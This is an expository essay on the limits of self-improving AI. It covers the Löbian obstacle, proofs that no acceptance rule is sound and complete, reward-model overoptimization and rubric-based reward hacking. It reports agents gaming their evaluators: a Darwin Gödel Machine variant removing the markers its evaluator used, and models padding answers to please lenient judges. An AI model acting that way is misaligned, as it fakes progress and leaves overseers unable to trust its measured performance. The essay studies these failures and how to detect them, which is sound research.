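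Simply letting the agent trust its successors would be a mistake. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when or by whom. It can press the button now or wait until the next step without changing itself. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or have proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is safe. At every later step it reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

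The Gödel machine has trouble reasoning about its present self as well as its successors. It can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the machine could "prove" anything, and by luck that might lead it to a perfect strategy. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine therefore can't rule out that staying as it is would turn out best, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better. Even doubling the proof searcher's speed is harder to justify than it first seemed.

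An agent could still prove that some rewrites are improvements. If pressing a lever gives the greatest possible reward at every step, a machine that is doing something else can prove that it should start pressing at once. It doesn't need to trust its later reasoning, because nothing it might find later could give a greater reward. Schmidhuber uses a similar example, but this is not the kind of self-improvement people hope for.

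The obstacle does not apply directly to agents that accept changes based on test results, because they never try to prove that their successors' reasoning is sound. Fallenstein and Soares expect related problems outside formal proof, and they cite a system that used probabilities to avoid the obstacle but ran into the procrastination paradox instead. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief designed to avoid the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and treats the obstacle as limiting recursive self-improvement but not ruling it out.

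### A candidate that defeats any acceptance rule

The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that reason by proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any acceptance rule that is a program and always finishes with a yes or a no, whether it uses proofs, tests or a trained model. They ask that the rule be sound, meaning it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete, meaning it never rejects one that is.

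A rule can trivially be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. The paper's first theorem is that no rule can be both for all possible programs.

The proof uses a toy score *J*. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain fixed input, and 0 if it does anything else, including running forever. Let the current agent *p* output 0, so that it scores 0. Let *V*(*p*, *q*) be the acceptance rule's verdict on replacing *p* with a candidate *q*, where 1 means accept. Now build a candidate that runs the rule on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

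$$\text{output of } q \;=\; 1 - V(p,q)$$

If the rule accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so the rule is unsound. If the rule rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is better than *p*, so the rule is incomplete. These are the only two possible verdicts. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to their own code, guarantees that such a *q* exists for every rule.

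The argument works for the toy score and for any other score that depends only on what a program does, as long as at least two programs get different scores.

A loop doesn't have to judge every candidate correctly if it can find a good one whenever one exists. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can guarantee this either, even if it can read the code of the improver that proposes the candidates. They construct an improver whose first candidate performs badly if the search picks it and well otherwise, and whose other candidates are all copies of the old agent. A search that picks the first candidate therefore gets no improvement, and one that picks a copy or gives up misses the only improvement on the list.

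Randomness doesn't help. If a rule that tosses coins gave the right answer at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, a program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a rule without randomness that is always right, which is impossible by the first theorem.

Keeping the rule secret helps in practice, because an improver that can't see the rule can't easily build the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, and an improver may learn to predict the rule from the rule's past decisions. Adding a second program to check the first leaves the second with the same problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a checker weaker than the system it checks has blind spots, and that a strong enough checker needs a checker of its own.

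### How much the theorem rules out

Moser and colleagues published computer-checked proofs of their main theorems, so the mathematics is not in doubt, but its implications for real self-improvement loops are less clear.

The theorem concerns the worst case, in which a bad candidate is deliberately built from the code of the rule it defeats. It does not estimate how often an ordinary improver would produce anything similar. Moser and colleagues present the candidate as a formal version of reward hacking, but observed reward hacking is usually cruder. Although the theorem applies to every check, a better check would have caught the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that removed the markers its evaluator relied on.

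The first theorem is also close to Rice's theorem, from 1953, which is that no program can correctly answer, for every program, a non-trivial question about what that program computes. "Is it better than *p*?" is such a question. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their contribution is to construct the bad candidate explicitly, extend the result to search and work out which restrictions restore the guarantees. Schmidhuber had already answered the objection from Rice's theorem in the Gödel machine paper, where he argued that the theorem covers infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

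A loop also doesn't need completeness. An engineer wouldn't mind rejecting a program that behaves well only when rejected, or missing a thousand good changes, if enough other good changes were accepted. The theorem excludes a fully automatic rule that accepts every improvement and nothing else, for any agent and improver. A self-improving agent could still improve a lot without such a rule.

A rule that accepts only proven improvements is sound if its proof system is sound, but it is incomplete and must miss infinitely many real improvements. In principle, a program could list every change the rule accepts by going through all possible proofs. No program can list every real improvement, because some changes are improvements only if the agent they replace runs forever, and no general method can confirm that a program never stops. If the rule missed only a finite number of real improvements,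 a program could add those to its list and so list them all, which is impossible.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a rule that depends on a person's judgment, since a person isn't a program guaranteed to finish with a fixed answer. This doesn't mean that human reviewers are reliable.

### What a time limit restores

The guarantees return if the loop works within fixed limits. It gives each candidate a fixed number of steps to answer, counts anything slower as a failure, and considers only a fixed number of proposals, with a limit on how long the improver may take to produce each one. The loop can then run every candidate and pick one that scores higher than the current agent. Moser and colleagues prove that this method never picks a candidate with a lower or equal score, and always picks a higher-scoring one if the proposals it considers include one.

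The earlier trick fails here because the bad candidate has to run the whole search inside itself. The search tries candidates for up to the full time limit, which takes longer than any one candidate is allowed, so the bad candidate runs out of time and scores zero.

Working loops such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already use time limits and finite budgets, though their tests are noisier than this exact calculation. For an agent that interacts with an environment, the guarantee needs further assumptions, including that the loop can calculate the exact probability of each response from the environment. That might be possible in a simulated game, but it isn't possible in a company that serves customers.

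The restored guarantee applies only to the score under the time limit, which is a proxy for what the agent can do. Moser and colleagues give an example in which this score rises while the number of tasks the agent can solve falls. The agent starts out solving all six tasks, but too slowly for any to count. In each round, a change makes it solve one more task quickly and fail one that it used to solve slowly.

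| Round | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, a perfect acceptance rule for the limited score approves every change. Over three rounds with 2*k* tasks, the limited score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*, so the agent ends up able to do half of what it could at the start. No candidate reads the rule's code or tries to fool it.

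The starting point is artificial, since an engineer who saw a perfect agent score zero would probably raise the time limit. In a milder version, a coding agent might stop investigating difficult bugs thoroughly because quick guesses score higher within the limit. Held-out tasks with the same time limit wouldn't reveal the loss.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing the agent with a much longer limit, which would reveal the lost abilities. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the improver adapts to the schedule of these longer tests. A longer limit also helps only when the proxy's flaw is that its limit is too short. If the tests don't measure whether anyone can maintain the repaired code, giving the agent more time won't reveal that the code is getting worse.

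## How can good performance on a task be written down?

An acceptance rule can be no better than the score it acts on. For bug fixing, the score comes from a test suite, but most work doesn't have one. Suppose an agent has to summarise a 200-page report on a proposed hospital for a director who has five minutes to read the summary. A good summary tells her what she has to decide, gets the facts right and doesn't waste her time. There are at least seven ways to turn these criteria into something a loop can use, and an agent could cheat on each of them.

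### Metrics, tests and proofs

The simplest measure is a formula. ROUGE, a standard metric for summaries, counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. With a reference in hand, scoring takes very little compute, and the score roughly indicates whether the two texts cover the same topics. But ROUGE would score "the board should approve the hospital" and "the board should not approve the hospital" as very similar, because they share nearly every word, although they have opposite meanings. An agent optimising for ROUGE would fill its summaries with phrases that are likely to appear in any reference, whether or not they are true.

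The reference may also be poor. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that, for one collection of news articles, people preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

Tests check definite properties. A program can confirm that the summary has fewer than 300 words, that it has a heading called "Recommendation" and that every figure in it also appears in the report. Such tests are quick to write and take little compute to run, and they would catch most invented numbers. They don't check whether the numbers matter or whether the summary says the right things about them. An agent could pass by copying a few figures from the report and putting them under the "Recommendation" heading.

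A formal specification with a proof checker offers more certainty. Someone would translate the report and the summary into logic, and the agent would have to prove that each claim in the summary follows from claims in the report. That would exclude unsupported claims, but only if the translation is faithful, which no proof can establish. The translation would also take far longer than writing the summary by hand. The specification also doesn't require the summary to include the important points. "The report concerns a hospital" follows from the report, so a summary containing only that sentence would pass.

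### Examples and comparisons

People can often recognise a good summary even if they can't define one. The director's office might have a few hundred old reports, each with a summary she liked, and engineers could train a model to imitate those summaries. The examples capture habits that nobody would think to write down, such as always putting the cost before the timetable. But collecting examples takes experts' time, and the examples don't show what made each summary good.

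Stiennon and colleagues point out that the usual way of training on examples rewards a model for predicting their exact words. It doesn't distinguish an invented fact from an unusual synonym, and it teaches the model to copy weak examples along with strong ones. Engineers could instead label summaries as good or bad and train a classifier to score new ones. But if the good summaries happened to use bullet points, the classifier might learn to reward bullet points, and an agent would soon add them to raise its score.

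Comparisons ask less of people, who only have to say which of two summaries is better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each summary a hidden score *r* and assumes that a person prefers summary *a* to summary *b* with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}}$$

Here *β* sets how noisy the choices are. With *β* at 1, a summary that scores one point higher than another is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is chosen 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every summary's score leaves these probabilities the same. A reward model reads a summary and outputs a score. Engineers train it by adjusting it until its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

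Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on such comparisons and released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site. They then used the reward model for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for the summaries of a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. People also judged summaries to be better when the model was optimised for the learned reward than when it was optimised for ROUGE.

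Comparisons are expensive, and people disagree. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A single scale also can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it combines the preferences of everyone who supplied comparisons. In an earlier project, the labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, but the researchers thought those summaries were fairly poor.

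Length is the obvious thing to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation. The summaries were limited to 48 tokens, or a few dozen words, so the longer ones may really have been more useful. Extra length would be a bigger problem for a director who has five minutes to read and no word limit on her summaries.

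### Rubrics and plain descriptions

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, much like a teacher's marking scheme. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. One version of their method has a judge decide whether each criterion holds, then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the judge finds it satisfied and 0 if not. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a pitfall 0.9. With those weights, a short rubric for the hospital summary might look like this:

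| Criterion | Weight | Short, accurate summary | Fuller summary with an invented figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the main recommendation | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the estimated cost | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Names the firm that wrote the report | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Claims nothing the report doesn't support | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **0.66** | **0.69** |

The summary with the invented figure scores higher. A heavier weight on the last criterion would fix this case, but each added item about content would reduce that criterion's share of the score again, and Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics had 7 to 20 items. The agent doesn't need to know the weights to exploit them, since it will learn by trial and error that mentioning more things raises its score.

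A rubric captures several aspects of quality, and people can read it and argue about it, but it misses anything its writer forgot to include. Each task also needs its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list, with items such as "the response is concise", made a poor training signal. They reduced the work by having a language model write each rubric from a reference answer.

The loosest measure is a plain description. The engineers tell a judge, usually another language model, that the summary is for a hospital director with five minutes to spare, and ask for a score from 1 to 10. This takes one model call and can cover anything that words can express, including faults that nobody listed in advance. But the score depends on how the judge reads the description. Chen and colleagues cite research in which model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer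 answers, answers in a particular position and answers they had written themselves. An agent could exploit the preference for length by padding its summary, and it might also learn to sound more certain than the report justifies.

### Can one number express any task?

A loop has to rank its candidates, so all seven measures usually end up as a single number. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claims that a single number is enough. Under his reward hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward received over time.

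Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

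| Condition | What it requires | A director who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two outcomes, even if the verdict is a tie | Can't say whether a blunt summary is better than a tactful one, worse, or just as good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Prefers short to medium, medium to long, and long to short |
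| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which she prefers | Wants summaries to average one page, so whether she accepts a long one depends on how short the others are |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Won't accept any chance of an invented figure, however small, in return for better writing |

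If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks every option as she does. A reward follows easily from it. After each step *t*, the agent receives the change in utility that the step produced:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where *h* is the history so far and *h*·*t* is the same history with the new step added. These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximising the total reward is the same as maximising utility.

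However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks. In one of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions and must take a different action in each state, but either pairing is acceptable.

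The hospital summary can supply a version of this. Suppose it has two sections, and the director wants a chart in exactly one of them. The agent gets a reward for each section that depends only on which section it is and whether it has a chart. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the rewards for a chart in the first and second sections, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ the rewards for plain text. Each of the two acceptable summaries has to score higher than both unacceptable ones, which have two charts or none. But

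$$(c_1 + t_2) + (t_1 + c_2) = (c_1 + c_2) + (t_1 + t_2)$$

The acceptable pair on the left has the same combined reward as the unacceptable pair on the right, so no choice of rewards can score every acceptable summary above every unacceptable one.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. They give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them, which is a greater difficulty for an agent meant to work anywhere.

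The chart problem is easy to fix by letting the state record what the agent did in the first section. The reward for the second section can then be 1 if exactly one of the two sections has a chart and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues note that adding such information to the state resolves counterexamples of this type. Abel and colleagues also describe a type in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues set that type aside because the two policies produce identical histories, so nobody could have grounds for preferring one.

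They also identify exactly what a Markov reward needs. In addition to the four conditions in the table, there must be a reward *r* and a discount *γ* between 0 and 1 such that putting a step *t* in front of any history *h* gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference about what follows but can't reverse it. The director's wish for one chart breaks this rule, because a chart in the first section makes a chart in the second a fault instead of an advantage. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions together are necessary and sufficient, and they published a version of the theorem in Lean.

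A better memory won't help if a goal breaks one of the first four conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward can't encode goals involving values that can't be compared or traded off. One response is to use several numbers for the reward instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, with enough numbers, a reward can pick out any set of acceptable policies, provided the policies involve no randomness. A loop could do this by accepting a new version only if its summaries read better and contain no more invented figures than before. However, it could no longer rank all candidates, since one may be more readable and another more accurate.

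For most practical purposes, then, one number or a few could express the task. But the theorems show only that a suitable number exists. For the hospital summary, the number might be how much the summary helps the director make the right decision, which no program can calculate from the text.

### When an agent optimises a learned score

A reward model estimates that number from data, and the estimate will be wrong in places. Measuring how much the errors matter would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

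The rise and fall in true quality mentioned earlier comes from these experiments, where the gold score dropped even while the proxy score kept rising. One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from what the model would normally write. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance it is back to zero, so all the optimisation has achieved nothing. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after looking at selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve with the same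 rise and fall.

Simple random error alone wouldn't make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise that varies just as much. Then a summary that scores two points above average on the proxy will, on average, be one point above average in true quality. Selecting more strictly by proxy score still improves true quality, but by half as much as it raises the proxy score. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the outputs become more unusual, or the noise must behave more strangely than in this simple case.

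Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the best gold score the model could reach.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar problem in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

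It is less clear whether more capable agents over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues found little difference between language models of two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this with other research in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards, and ended up with higher proxy scores and lower true scores than weaker agents. This matters particularly for a self-improving loop, because if agents that get better at the task also get better at exploiting its measure, a score that was safe to optimise in early rounds may become unsafe later.

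Fresh human judgments help because they cover the new kinds of output that the agent has started to produce. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on these judgments slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a figure on what more comparisons can buy. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

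$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence allowed from the original model. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit, so moving further from the original model is useless or harmful without more data. The logarithm makes data a very weak lever. In the simplest form of the law, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

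In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula for *M* explained at least 97% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply in either version. The theory assumes that whoever picks the comparisons knows nothing about the quality of the answers. A loop that asked people about the comparisons where its reward model's predictions were least certain might get more information from each label.

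### What happens when rubrics become rewards

Rubrics seemed likely to help because they tell the judge what to look for. Gunjal and colleagues used them to train a model with seven billion parameters on medical questions. On HealthBench, a test that uses rubrics written by doctors, the model's score was up to 31% higher in relative terms than that of a model trained on a judge's direct scores from 1 to 10. Training worked best when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score, rather than when the weights of separate criteria were added up.

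In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the source of the rubric made a clear difference:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's direct score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

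Models can evidently write rubrics about as well as people if they have a good answer to work from. But showing the judge that answer without any rubric produced nearly two-thirds of the total improvement.

The 31% figure is also questionable because the model that judged the training graded the benchmark too, so some of the gain may have come from learning what that model rates highly. The same method brought a 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. That result is more trustworthy because the choice of judge hardly affects the score.

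Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this directly. They used one judge for training and checked its verdicts against three stronger models from different companies. Before any training, they measured how often each candidate judge disagreed with the majority of the three:

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
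|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The weaker judges mostly err by being too generous, and an agent can exploit that kind of error. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. On medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science the share rose from 63% to 75%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which cover all criteria, but a judge that looks tolerable on ordinary answers can clearly do much worse on answers that have adapted to it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15%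 and 28% and didn't climb.

The judges made three ordinary types of error, each making up roughly a third of the cases. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, such as an answer that gave the cost but not the source of the funding when the criterion required both. They also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted related ideas in place of the right ones. The proportions were almost the same for both judges.

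The better judge still didn't solve the problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness, which would leave the hospital director worse off overall.

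The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easy, but listing every way it could mislead is nearly impossible. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and prohibition criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) draws attention to the safety criteria, such as advising the user to see a doctor, which a model can satisfy by adding a standard disclaimer.

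Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the weights and retrain, so the cause isn't certain. They also ran each setup only once. Their final arbiters were models too, which could share a bias. Model judges tend to favour long answers, but these chose the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result. The judges and the trained models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so today's error rates may be lower. But better judging wouldn't fix a rubric that leaves out what matters.

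Several groups are looking for ways to notice the problem during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes comparing how likely the model is to produce its rubric-guided answers when it can see the rubric and when it can't. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time real quality peaked, while the training score kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's throughout training and treats a widening gap as the warning sign, since a constant bias in either judge would leave the gap unchanged. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can identify when a model starts to exploit those biases.

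### Which signals can a loop rely on?

Chen and colleagues rank the available signals by how much a loop can rely on them. Proof checkers come first, because a correct checker never accepts a false proof. Execution comes second. Tests, compilers and benchmarks are reliable about what they check, but they don't check everything. Learned judges, including reward models and language models that apply a rubric, come third. The model's own confidence, or the consistency of its answers over several attempts, comes last. It takes almost no effort to obtain and is the easiest signal to game.

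The order is sensible, but it ranks signals by how faithfully they apply a standard, not by how good the standard is. A proof checker would accept the one-sentence summary about the hospital. The more reliable signals also apply to fewer tasks. Few tasks allow proofs, more allow tests, and a model can produce a judgment on anything.

The lower signals may still be useful if nothing optimises them. The measure that detected over-training in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments came from the model's own probabilities, and it tracked real quality more closely than the weak judge did. It would probably stop being useful if a loop started selecting for it.

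Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement in the papers they surveyed use the signals at the top of the ranking. AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, an earlier Google system that found new mathematical constructions, both scored their candidates by running them. Systems that try to do whole research projects rely heavily on judges, and their results are weaker. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Nobody yet has the common scale needed to measure it, which would have to cover improvements as different as a faster algorithm and a better essay.

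Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, counted the improvement loops people have built in 22 fields and placed each field on a rung from 1 to 5 according to how its practical work is checked. Rung 1 is for tests and exact answers, rung 2 for simulations, rung 3 for reproductions of a published result, rung 4 for laboratory procedures and rung 5 for expert rubrics with no correct answer. Of the 55 loops they found, 53 were on the first three rungs. The rank correlation between a field's rung and its number of loops was −0.75, where −1 would mean that every step down in checkability brought fewer loops.

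Models answer exam questions in law, history and economics about as well as those in many fields that do have loops, and the correlation stayed at −0.67 after Tan and colleagues allowed for differences in how well models do in each subject. Weaker performance in the subjects on the lower rungs therefore doesn't seem to explain the correlation. But the correlation doesn't show that loops fail where checking is hard. Researchers naturally start where checking is easy, so some of the fields without loops may be ones that nobody has seriously tried.

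A task can also move within the ranking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of checkable answers and rubrics worked better than training on either alone, and a single task can use the same mixture. Chen and colleagues mention research that makes outputs easier to audit claim by claim. The hospital agent could be required to attach to each claim the sentence in the report that supports it. A program could then confirm that the sentence exists, and the judge would only have to decide whether it supports the claim. Whether the director needed that claim would still be a matter of judgment.

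## What should count when the tasks are not fixed in advance?

A new version of an agent may fix more bugs than the old one but write worse summaries. Whether it is better overall depends on how much each kind of task matters, and on how many extra bug fixes make up for one worse summary. The test results don't settle either point. In the loops that work today, a person settles both by choosing a benchmark. A loop meant to improve at any task has no such benchmark, so it needs another way to determine what counts.

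### Weights and scales

Suppose version A of an agent fixes 60% of the bugs in a test set, and a judge gives its summaries an average grade of 5 out of 10. Version B fixes 45% of the bugs and gets a 7 for its summaries. Dividing the grades by ten puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1. If bugs have weight *w* and summaries have the rest, the overall scores are

$$A = 0.60w + 0.50(1-w), \qquad B = 0.45w + 0.70(1-w)$$

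| Weight on bugs | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.520 | 0.650 | B |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.575 | B |
| 70% | 0.570 | 0.525 | A |
| 80% | 0.580 | 0.500 | A |

The ranking reverses when the weight on bugs passes about 57%, so a software company and a hospital could correctly choose different versions from the same results.

Dividing the grades by ten was also a choice. Perhaps this judge never gives less than a 4, and gives summaries by human experts an 8. It would then be reasonable to count a 4 as zero and an 8 as one, which gives A's summaries 0.25 and B's 0.75. With 70% of the weight still on bugs, A now scores 0.495 and B 0.540, so changing only how the grades are scaled makes B the winner instead of A.

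A plain average, such as the average grade AIDE² uses, doesn't avoid these choices. If a benchmark happens to contain 80 bugs and 20 reports, averaging over tasks gives bugs 80% of the weight.

A geometric mean removes part of the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research skill, uses one to compare models' final results. It rescales each task so that a naive solution scores 0 and the best human expert's solution scores 1, then multiplies the scores for eight tasks together and takes the eighth root. Doubling all the scores on one task would raise every model's mean by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged, but moving the zero point could still change it. A single failure also lowers a geometric mean sharply. A model that matches the expert on seven tasks and never beats the naive solution on the eighth gets about 0.56 (the benchmark counts such a failure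 as 0.01), whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.88.

Comparing two versions of an agent requires weighting the tasks unless one version is better at all of them, which is rare in practice. Even within a single benchmark, a typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine broke nearly as many tasks as it fixed.

The agent must also be unable to change the weights. Otherwise, version A could raise its score from 0.52 to 0.58 by moving weight from summaries to bugs, without getting better at either task.

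### Counting every possible task

One way to avoid choosing is to give every possible task the same weight. Unfortunately, this makes all agents equal.

Suppose an agent has to guess the third digit of a sequence of zeros and ones after seeing that the first two are both 1. The sequence could be 111 or 110, so an agent that expects the pattern to continue and an agent that expects it to break are each right about one of the two. The same is true for every other start, so across all eight sequences every method of guessing is right exactly half the time. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this for search in their 1997 "no free lunch" theorems. They showed that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice, including random picking, do equally well when their performance is averaged with equal weight over every possible way of scoring a finite set of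 candidates.

The usual reply is that real tasks aren't spread evenly over all the possibilities. In nearly all the tasks in that average, results on one part of the task give no information about the rest. Real bugs resemble other bugs, and an agent can learn from the resemblance. This is a good reply, but it means somebody has to say how real tasks are distributed.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an answer that doesn't depend on any particular list of tasks. They defined the universal intelligence of an agent as

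$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *π* is the agent, described by what it does after each possible history. *μ* is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum covers every computable task and gives more weight to simpler ones. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

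A loop couldn't use this as its score because no program can compute *K* for every environment. There is no general way to be sure that a shorter program doesn't exist. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation that samples random programs in a very small programming language and tests the agent on them.

It is also unclear why anyone should want these weights. A program that simulated a hospital and its director would be enormous, so writing her summaries would get almost no weight. The formula doesn't imply that an agent that does well in a vast range of simple environments would also learn to write summaries. A defender of the weights could argue that it would, because such an agent must be good at learning, and this may be true of many agents.

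The more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's definition fixes a reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because one machine can run another's programs through a translator, which adds only a constant number of bits. But each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

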